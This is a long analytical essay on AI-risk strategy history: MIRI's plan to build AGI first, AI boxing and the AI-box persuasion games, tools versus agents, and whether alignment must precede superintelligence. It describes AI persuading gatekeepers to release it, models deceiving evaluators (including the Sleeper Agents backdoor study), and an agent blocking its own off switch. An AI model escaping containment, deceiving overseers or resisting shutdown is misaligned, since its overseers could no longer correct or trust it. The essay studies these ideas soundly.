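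The mathematics results also count against a lead that no one can close. Williams reports that in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, an idea leaked between competitors, much as Hanson said ideas do. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached their results separately within about two months of each other. The leading companies have stayed close together so far, but an AI that could rapidly improve itself might still give its developer a lasting lead, so the claim is *open*.

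Once progress began to follow spending on chips, researchers had good reason to stop planning for a small team building AGI in a basement. Byrnes complains that many now treat that scenario as a joke, and he is right that ridicule doesn't refute it. His own version would look much stronger if someone used a few chips to train a small brain-like system to do something that language models can't.

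## The plan for a careful team to build it first

If a small team could build AGI, a careless team might build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. MIRI's early plan was for a careful team to build it first. That plan could have been a bad idea even if every prediction behind it was right.

### The case for building it

The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's "just go do it" in 2013 went roughly like this:

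1. Someone will eventually build AGI, and civilization is not getting ready for it.
2. Nobody can add safety to a finished AGI, so its builders must design for safety from the start.
3. The first AGI should therefore come from people who have taken the danger seriously all along.
4. A safe AGI is little help if a careless group builds an unsafe one a year later, so the first AGI must be able to prevent that.

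Because safety had to be designed in from the start, MIRI did not simply offer advice. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He also thought that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, would be far easier than achieving a worldwide political change.

In June 2015, just after he became head of MIRI, Nate Soares replied to Wei Dai, who had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004. Soares could see only two ways to a good outcome, either an aligned AGI strong enough to stop unaligned ones from improving themselves out of control or a very large amount of global coordination. Both looked hard to him, but the aligned AGI looked slightly more promising. He accepted that MIRI's research might bring AGI closer, but he would rather have ten years and systems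 built on well-understood foundations than twenty years and systems made from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

### One decisive act

MIRI first aimed for an AI that would look after the whole future, guided by what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. It later chose a smaller target, an AI limited to certain scientific and engineering tasks. Developers would use it for one "pivotal act" that would stop anyone from building an AGI that could destroy the world. People could then take their time over everything else. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) dates the change to around 2016, though without much confidence.

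Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls that her colleagues discussed melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, they told her the act had to be much bigger. Soares described his best concrete idea as an AI just capable enough to design nanotechnology that could copy a human mind onto a computer. He said he had never been especially confident in it.

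MIRI (2017) gave a fuller account in a fundraising post, working backward from a good future. Humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wanted. Before that, someone would have to end the period of acute danger, most likely with a technology that a limited AGI had helped invent. The AGI's builders would need tight security, a detailed understanding of what each part of their system was doing, and enough of a lead to spend a lot of time on safety. MIRI did not think any existing project met all its conditions.

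The plan called for a "minimal" AGI because each extra ability is one more thing to align and can go wrong. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* says developers should over-engineer the system for safety as well as keep its abilities to a minimum. This corrected some readers, who thought "minimal" meant developers could do the minimum of safety work. The paper adds that managers without technical training should have no power to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project.

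A deliberately limited AI can stop everyone else only if they are far behind. According to Taylor, people at MIRI expected such a gap because they expected a fast takeoff, so the plan is much weaker without one. Whatever the AI does to stop them must also have a lasting effect. Dai points out that if someone destroyed all the GPUs, everyone would start making new ones the next day.

### Did MIRI mean to build it itself?

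The Machine Intelligence Research Institute at first intended to build a Friendly AI itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose on tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us."

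By 2013 MIRI's leaders disagreed about whether MIRI should try to build Friendly AI itself. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure. When the two revised the bylaws early that year, they agreed as a compromise that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise people and, "as necessary, implement" a smarter-than-human AI with humane goals. Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first. That October, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky's group that the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", as long as the project that did it was far more concerned about safety than any existing one.

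In 2015 Soares wrote that MIRI was not attempting to build an AGI "right now" and called its chances of being first "not great". After the 2017 fundraising post, at least two people read its list of steps as MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications* says that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". The fundraising post supports this reading, since it gave MIRI the much narrower job of studying what kinds of AGI would be easiest to align and sharing the results with developers.

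Dai reopened the question in 2025 by writing that MIRI had planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected, having spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered them trying to solve alignment, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between planning to take over the world and advising whoever was about to build AGI anyway. Dai changed his wording to "world-altering". Soares had made a similar complaint about Taylor's memories of MIRI, saying he meant humanity when he talked about what "we" must do.

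Dai and Habryka are mostly describing different years. Dai was writing about 2013 and earlier, while Habryka's memories begin around 2015. After rereading the old arguments, Habryka accepted that some people really had wanted to build it. The documents suggest that for roughly its first decade MIRI intended to build a Friendly AI, that it kept the option as a last resort from 2013, and that it then worked mainly on theory that other developers might use. Yudkowsky's intentions are harder to trace, partly because MIRI kept much of its research confidential after 2017. Dai thinks Yudkowsky remained the most eager of anyone at MIRI to help build such an AI.

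### Wei Dai's objections

Someone defending the plan today might say that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, so it was worth a try. Dai argues that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, for reasons that people could have seen at the time:

- MIRI would have relied on its own new and controversial theory of ethics.
- A small team was unlikely to find every hidden danger in time.
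- Success would have given a few people the power to alter or destroy the world.
- Most of the world would have refused to trust MIRI with this, had anyone asked.
- The plan encouraged rivals, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention.

Dai argues that a team careful enough to see that it could not rule out hidden dangers would never have launched its AI, making the plan pointless, while a team that launched anyway would have been reckless. He compares this with cryptography, where experts publish their security proofs and have strong incentives to find flaws in one another's work. Even so, some widely used systems turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had relied on a false assumption. A small team working fast and in secret would have had a harder problem and far fewer people checking its work.

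One commenter replied that a team can try to solve the problem, check its solution many times, and build nothing if it doesn't find one. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of recklessness. Even if the team built nothing, its work could still be useful if other developers could use what it learned, but Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that he had little hope of helping other projects in this way. Dai was not satisfied, because he wanted thousands of researchers to examine such a system over years or decades, which was impossible under a plan that depended on speed and secrecy.

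Some evidence suggests that people could have raised these objections at the time. In 2004 Dai suggested that the institute might do more good by publicizing the dangers of unsafe AI and looking into ways to make people smarter. In an old exchange about Yudkowsky's plan to solve the philosophical problems himself, Dai asked how the rest of a team would catch the mistakes of its only philosopher. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early list of open questions about strategy, included how to be sure that a Friendly AI team would be altruistic. Dai offers less evidence that anyone then objected to the lack of public consent.

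### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes answered Dai, partly as devil's advocate. He said the plan's supporters had always thought it was a very bad plan, but that every other plan was worse, so listing its faults did not refute it. Byrnes expects someone to build superintelligence sooner or later. He argued that even a large international project would probably use untested philosophy, overlook hidden dangers, put a few insiders in a position to seize power, and expose the public to risks it had not accepted. If the project waited for the whole world to agree, he said, someone else would finish first.

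He also doubted that MIRI's plan to build an AI had drawn in rivals. He guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail and were not racing against it. MIRI's publicity may have had more effect, but MIRI could have publicized the danger without trying to build an AI.

Dai's own alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, who could later work on safety. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so more of them would probably speed up both.

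He is right that a plan has to be compared with its alternatives, and his objection to the genius plan is good. But the alternatives can have the same faults to very different degrees. A project that thousands of outsiders could inspect would probably miss fewer dangers than a secret team, and an elected government has at least some claim to act for the public. His belief that nobody can prevent superintelligence for long also depends heavily on AGI needing little computing power. If it needs warehouses full of chips, as the leading language models do, governments can find and count them. A halt is then a real alternative, though difficult, and it would avoid most of the faults on Dai's list.

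### Why MIRI gave up

In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to understand and align than a neural network, and it kept most of this research private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

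MIRI's leaders had not adopted Dai's view. They were still looking for projects that might lead to "the first AGI systems being built on alignable foundations", and they remained pessimistic about most other researchers' proposals. MIRI turned to policy later. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development. Soares had ranked the two routes in the opposite order in 2015. By December, MIRI (2024) considered a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the research.

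MIRI had a good reason to give up, since it had spent years on the research and could see it wasn't working. But this was a reason to think the plan was too difficult, not a reason to think it would have been wrong to carry out. Another group with a more promising theory could revive the plan without answering any of Dai's objections.

### The companies that took up the argument

Amodei's company, Anthropic, now makes a similar argument on a far larger scale. It regards AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet builds it, and calls this a calculated bet in its constitution for Claude. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

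Anthropic argues, as MIRI did, that someone will build AGI and that the builders should be careful people, but its circumstances don't match MIRI's plan. MIRI wanted a project with a long lead and builders who understood their system in detail. None of the leading AI companies has pulled far ahead of the others, and their training methods leave much of their models' inner workings obscure. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares describes current AI as "grown not crafted" and argues for an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

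The commenter who defended careful teams against Dai took a position close to Anthropic's. He thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to think they are careful and others are reckless. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three have the same reason to build.

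Yudkowsky himself had criticized this way of thinking in 2008. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that people who warn that careless projects will "beat you to the punch" seem to find that prospect more real than their own chance of making a fatal mistake. He had talked that way too, before he realized that even the best project available could get everyone killed.

MIRI's version of the plan was *bypassed* because MIRI never had a design it could launch. Whether a careful developer should build AGI because others will is still *open*. The argument for building is stronger if the developer's entry hardly speeds up its rivals, and weaker if a halt to AGI development is possible. A developer that accepts the argument can also campaign for a halt while it builds, and has good reason to, since by its own account it builds only because nobody has stopped the others.

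## Keeping an AI in a box as a fallback

A careful team might finish an AI before knowing whether its goals were safe. People new to this problem often proposed boxing the AI, which meant keeping it on a sealed computer with only a narrow channel to its operators until the team was sure the AI was safe.

### Boxes, oracles and tools

Discussions of boxing often conflated it with two other ideas, oracle AI and tool AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. A tool, as Karnofsky used the word, works out the options and displays them, and has no goal of its own that a misleading answer could serve.

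"Box" describes an AI's connections to the outside world, "oracle" describes what it does, and "tool" describes how it works internally. A robot locked in a laboratory is boxed but is not an oracle, while an AI that answers anyone's questions over the internet is an oracle with few limits on its connections. A route planner is a tool that nobody has a reason to box.

### Who relied on the box

Yudkowsky never treated boxing as a fallback. In a short dialogue he wrote in 2002, one speaker proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware, and another replies that a smarter-than-human AI would convince its keepers to let it out, because "Humans are not secure."

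The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, he thought simulated evolution inside a virtual world was both the most likely and the safest route to advanced AI. The simulation would contain "no red pills", meaning nothing that could let an AI out into the real world, as the red pill lets people out in the film *The Matrix*.

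By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly sealed virtual world was impossible, or at least pointless, and that a superintelligence that wanted to leave one almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for early and weaker AIs, so that their makers could study them before giving them any power. Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence*, treating limits on what an AI can do as temporary help at best, because its builders would eventually have to get its goals right.

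The best-known writers did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence for long. The belief that a box would make alignment unnecessary came mostly from people new to the subject, and Yudkowsky designed an experiment to change their minds.

### The AI-box experiment

Several people had told Yudkowsky that they could not imagine anything an AI might say to make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat while the other person played its gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refused to release him, Yudkowsky would pay. Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean, who played that July for $20, both let him out.

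Those games had no agreed rules except the minimum time and secrecy, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterward. The person playing the AI may not offer the person playing the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player decides how tests within the story turn out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and the AI produces one, the cure works. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

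In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reported three more games, which he played after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. They seemed to him more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the next two, which brought his total to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

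Those results are enough to refute the narrow claim that people who cannot imagine being persuaded cannot be persuaded. Two such people changed their minds after one conversation with another person. But we can learn almost nothing from the games about how often a real box would fail, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time, the gatekeepers volunteered, and the stakes varied enormously. He himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the transcripts secret because he didn't want readers to see what had worked and decide that they would have held out. That was a reasonable worry, but it means nobody else can judge whether his arguments would have moved a trained operator.

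The game was also easier for the AI in some ways than escaping a real box would be, because a gatekeeper who opens an imaginary box endangers nobody. It was harder in others, because a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years instead of two hours, and against a more intelligent opponent than Yudkowsky. A large bet makes the game harder to interpret, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the AI's arguments.

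Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by a player who let the AI out. In the discussion under *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, one commenter claimed never to have lost as gatekeeper. Another planned to answer every argument with the same refusal, which would amount to "being bored for two hours". That strategy is a good way to win the game, but an operator who ignores everything an AI says has no reason to run it.

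### What experiments on persuasion add

Researchers can now test persuasion with real AIs and thousands of people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In most of them, an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

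The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the type of human persuader. In a separate test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

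The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later.

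Persuasion is much weaker when a chatbot has to hide it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot built for the study. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion on a proposed income of $1,500 a month had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance, though a broader three-question scale did show a small effect. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on the $1,500 proposal by 21 points.

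The chatbot had few openings for its hidden arguments. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. More exposure did not seem to make the arguments more effective. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing the arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

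AI persuasion is hard to find outside lab studies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of real-world AI persuasion. But he points out that persuasion matters for control over AI as well as for elections, because an AI that cannot act for itself might convince people to act for it.

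A gatekeeper's situation is more like the open conversation than the hidden one, since the gatekeeper talks with the AI and reads what it writes. The 21 points are therefore more relevant, and they support Yudkowsky's view. The fading matters less for a box than for an election, because a gatekeeper who gives in once may not get a chance to reconsider. But the people in these experiments were only stating an opinion or giving away part of a small bonus, and nobody had trained them to refuse. Neither study tested whether an AI could get someone to break a serious rule. Both also mostly report averages across participants, while a box's security may depend on the least careful gatekeeper.

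### Why a safe box is hard to use

Even if gatekeepers could resist all persuasion, boxing an AI would make it less useful. People build an AI to get something from it, and whatever they get can affect the world outside. Chalmers noted that this is true even if they only watch the AI, because they may act on what they learn. If they ask it questions, they will act on the answers. He expected many of the benefits of advanced AI to come from giving it more access, for example to the internet. He also thought information going in was a risk, since an AI that understood people well would be better at influencing them. A strict box would therefore have to keep the AI from talking to its makers and from learning about them, which would rule out most of its uses.

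*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* illustrates how hard it is to use even a single answer from an AI safely. An AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot work out for themselves how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the answer without checking it or go without the cure. Today another AI could predict the folding, but people would then have to trust that AI.

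The same trade-off appears in the persuasion experiments. Slowing the AI down made it less persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that people also felt they had learned less from it. Narrowing the channel reduces both the risk and the value, and no setting gives operators a superintelligence's full usefulness without any of its influence.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky wanted to avoid the problem by building a tool, an AI that nobody would need to confine. It would differ from both kinds of oracle he had seen discussed, which were a hostile AI that people controlled by force and an AI that its builders had carefully designed to want to be helpful. He thought the second kind was probably as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

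He explained the difference with two simple programs. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, so he expected they could do the same in AGI. A tool might even help people work out how to build a safe agent, making the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

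Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to program. A tool needs some standard for choosing what to display, and that standard can go wrong. In an example he took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is coming soon and nothing can prevent it. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

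He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of advice. People notice the programs that show them things, but most code acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars correct skids, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out when getting their approval isn't worth the trouble.

Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendly AI either, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair criticism of MIRI's research, but it does not make tools any more likely to outcompete agents. Developers also had reason to prefer agents even without a race for power, because ordinary customers wanted them.

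### How developers opened the box

The first popular chatbots were closer to the tool Karnofsky had described. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply in text, and the user decided what to do with the answer. But it was less transparent than Karnofsky's tool, because nobody could inspect how it weighed its options.

Developers soon connected their chatbots to the internet and other software. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. In January 2025 OpenAI introduced Operator, which filled in forms and placed orders on websites. Users began to give agents access to their email and other accounts. By 2026 such features were so common that Velez and colleagues put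 web search and code completion into their own chatbot to make it resemble the popular ones.

No AI had to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out, because developers wanted to connect their models to the internet and other tools to make them more useful. A model that cannot search the web gives outdated answers. If it cannot run the code it writes, the user has to find the mistakes. An assistant that sends an email and books the meeting saves more work than one that only drafts the email.

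Chalmers also wanted a boxed AI to know as little as possible about people. Developers had broken this condition before any customer used their language models, because the models learn from human writing.

Papers on containment from the early 2010s mostly examined whether a box could contain an AI, and seldom whether anyone would want to keep it there. One reader of Chalmers's paper saw this problem and expected developers to test AIs in isolation but not to confine them permanently. People want machines that help them reach their goals, the reader reasoned, and a machine confined to a virtual world cannot do that.

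### Weak systems and strong ones

Boxing has been bypassed as a general fallback. Yudkowsky may be right that no box could hold a superintelligence, but nobody has built a superintelligence to test the claim. His argument may have convinced some researchers to stop relying on boxes. Companies had a simpler reason, which didn't depend on the results of his five AI-box games.

Letting the weak systems of 2023 out of the box was justified. They made things up and lost track of long tasks, and with a web browser they could do little harm that a person could not do already. Sealing them off would have made them much less useful and protected people from very little. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and it does not show that containment is never worthwhile.

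Karnofsky's essay suggests a better way to decide how much freedom to give an AI. For tools that collect their own data, he proposed that people review each request at first, then drop a particular review once experience had shown that the step worked. Developers have partly followed this approach. Some programming agents, for example, ask for permission before they run a command, and users can turn off these requests. But a company whose rivals have dropped a check has a reason to drop its own, whether or not it has the evidence Karnofsky asked for.

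Stronger systems need a separate justification, especially now that some released agents have caused real incidents. Chalmers's argument implies that a box works best on weak AIs, which hardly need one, and worst on a superintelligence. A box would be most useful for AIs in between, which could do serious damage but could not outwit everyone watching them. Researchers have since studied how close supervision can get useful work from models they do not trust.

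It is still unclear whether temporary confinement would help with AIs much stronger than today's. Confinement would be least disruptive before release, when no customers depend on the model yet. Even then, it would disrupt companies that use their own models for a growing share of their research, because a confined model could do much less of that work.

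## The argument that alignment must be solved first

If a superintelligence can't be contained for long, its builders have to get its goals right before they switch it on. Early writers on AI risk therefore wanted alignment solved first. But "first" could mean before anyone deploys any AI, builds AGI, or builds a superintelligence, and these are very different demands.

### First before what?

Few people thought that all AI development should wait until alignment was solved. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* limited the institute's interest to "smart, cross-domain, human-plus-equivalent, self-improving" AI, which nobody had built. In a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky called statistical machine learning "fine" at its level of power at the time, but said he would worry much more about the same algorithms running on a computer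 the size of the moon.

MIRI thought that alignment had to come before AGI. In its 2013 list of theses, it argued that a self-improving AI might take off while still too crude to preserve its own goals, for example by rewriting itself through trial and error. A careful project therefore had to finish before a sloppier one got that far. Anyone who expected a fast takeoff had little reason to distinguish AGI from superintelligence, since one would become the other within weeks. If the change takes years, the distinction matters because developers can study an AGI and use it to work on alignment before a superintelligence exists.

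Many researchers still hold that alignment must be solved before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that it must be solved before AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says it must be solved before AI substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes much of Yudkowsky's reasoning but agrees that there will be a first try that has to succeed.

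By 2022, Yudkowsky's standard for "solved" was low. He would accept an AI that could carry out a world-changing engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the problem was solvable, writing that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### The premises

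The argument has five premises:

1. A failure with a superintelligence cannot be undone.
2. Its worst faults do not show in weaker systems.
3. Fixes that work on weaker systems stop working.
4. Nobody can add safety to a finished design.
5. Weaker AIs will not solve the problem for us.

The irreversibility of a failure does little by itself to show that alignment must be solved first. A parachute has to work the first time someone jumps with it, but its makers can first test it with weighted dummies as often as they like. The argument's other premises are reasons to think that AI developers have no comparably good tests, or could not make use of what they learned from them.

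*AGI Ruin* adds a deadline, because Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought humanity had both a deadline and only one try at alignment, and that either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards.

### What 10,000 successes prove

Suppose an AI passes the same kind of test 10,000 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003, so the developers can be fairly confident that the AI fails less than once in 3,300 cases.

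This holds only if the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If one real case in a hundred is of a kind that never came up in testing, the AI might fail in all of those, so the developers can rule out only a failure rate above roughly 1 percent. If every real case is of a kind that never came up in testing, the 10,000 successes put no limit on the failure rate.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about this in 2013. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky distrusted every statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted them, but only for what they actually guaranteed. If 1,000 independent draws from an unchanging barrel had gone well, he would believe that the next had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly. But he did not consider 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world to be draws from the same barrel. He also argued that an AI that became superintelligent would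 gain options it had never had, as in his story of the AI that made people smile.

Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. An AI that blindly repeated whatever had worked 10,000 times would break as soon as Google changed its web address, so he argued that any AI capable enough to be dangerous must cope well with change. Yudkowsky pointed to human brains, which evolved because they had worked in the past and now have to deal with high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that people "don't go that haywire".

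Steinhardt's argument is a good one about competence. An AI that copes with a new web address can still achieve its goal, but this doesn't show that the goal is the one its programmers intended. People can be very good at finding sugar and still eat too much of it. Amodei's suggestion that an AI might have to be fairly safe to work at all has the same weakness. Customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions, so usefulness and good behavior go together to some extent, but only where customers can see the behavior.

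### Why Yudkowsky wanted proofs

Yudkowsky wanted proofs about how an AI reasons and changes itself, not about the outside world, for which he said logic was a bad fit. If each self-modification has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, they survive *n* modifications with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million risk each time, the goals have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a million changes. MIRI wrote of a billion changes, and a 90 percent chance of surviving that many requires a risk per change of about one in ten billion. Developers would need some 30 billion flawless trials to establish such a rate by testing.

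The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, that nobody repairs them, and that the AI rewrites itself an enormous number of times. Companies have so far improved their models mostly by training new versions, which they can test before release. Yudkowsky's demand for proof was reasonable for the self-rewriting AI he had in mind, but it is much less compelling for these models.

Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that those methods work because a Mars rover operates in an extremely restricted environment, since in space "there's not that much stuff." He thought complicated environments were a reason to rely more on statistics and less on proof, the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion.

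### Can safety come later?

Yudkowsky thought a project would have to build in safety "from the ground up", though not in every component. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might one day sell, built with neural networks that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to put such a module into a Friendly AI as long as its learning algorithm was well understood and the module made no decisions. He was much more pessimistic about starting with a large AI assembled from many parts and trying to add a safe architecture on top.

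Steinhardt saw "more of a sliding scale", in which the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least research but much more outreach, presumably because developers have to be persuaded before they begin.

In an exchange with Steinhardt about off switches, Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from shutting it down. Steinhardt suggested running the AI on a machine that checks an input every thousand steps or so and halts if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it, and that the mind would build itself a machine without the switch as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that maximizes its utility but always keeps the switch working. He conceded that this agent would block a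 hand it saw reaching for the switch, but he still thought researchers should solve several simpler problems first.

MIRI never found such a design, as Yudkowsky reported in *AGI Ruin*. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called this weak evidence that the problem is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

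Christiano had challenged the premise about finished designs more directly in November 2016, when he proposed that researchers concentrate on "prosaic AGI", which developers would build with ordinary machine learning and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave this at least a 10 percent chance. Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since one has to rule out everything anyone might try. If someone did show it, the result would be extremely useful, because the world would know that it had to coordinate instead of hoping to catch up on alignment later.

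He still shared MIRI's urgency about alignment, because building prosaic AGI would not necessarily teach anyone how to align it. He thought researchers could start at once, since they already knew roughly what such a system would look like, and he saw no need to replace machine learning with something cleaner. His choice of what to study has held up much better than MIRI's, since large language models came out of ordinary machine learning.

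In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) treated accidents as a practical problem in machine learning. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and listed five research problems, such as how to keep a system from causing side effects. MIRI started its own machine-learning agenda that year, with a stricter test for solutions. Taylor (2016) wrote that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI not knowing a fact it could discover or being unable to think of a particular strategy.

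### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2022

By 2022 the argument was about language models as well as hypothetical machines. Christiano almost entirely accepted the premise that failure is irreversible. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI would permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that the first critical try must succeed. His main objection was that Yudkowsky kept moving from that claim to the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier experiments, which Christiano denied.

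Yudkowsky wrote that people could gather all sorts of information from experiments on weaker systems, but that many of the faults that matter would be missing from those systems. His main example was an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If this problem arises after about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems have appeared, the rest will first appear in an AI that may already be hiding things.

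Christiano replied that researchers can deliberately produce deception in weaker systems and study it there. Once they solve it, they can go on to study the remaining problems, and if they fail, later problems won't matter because everyone will be dead. This is a good answer if the problems arrive one after another, but Yudkowsky expected many to arrive at about the same time, after a sharp gain in ability.

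Researchers have since done some of what Christiano suggested. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. MIRI worries that people will dismiss such behavior because the first models to attempt it are bad at it. The warning is sensible, but a model that lies badly is what a researcher would want to study first. The experiment is evidence against any strong version of the claim that serious faults stay hidden, though it cannot show how many other faults do.

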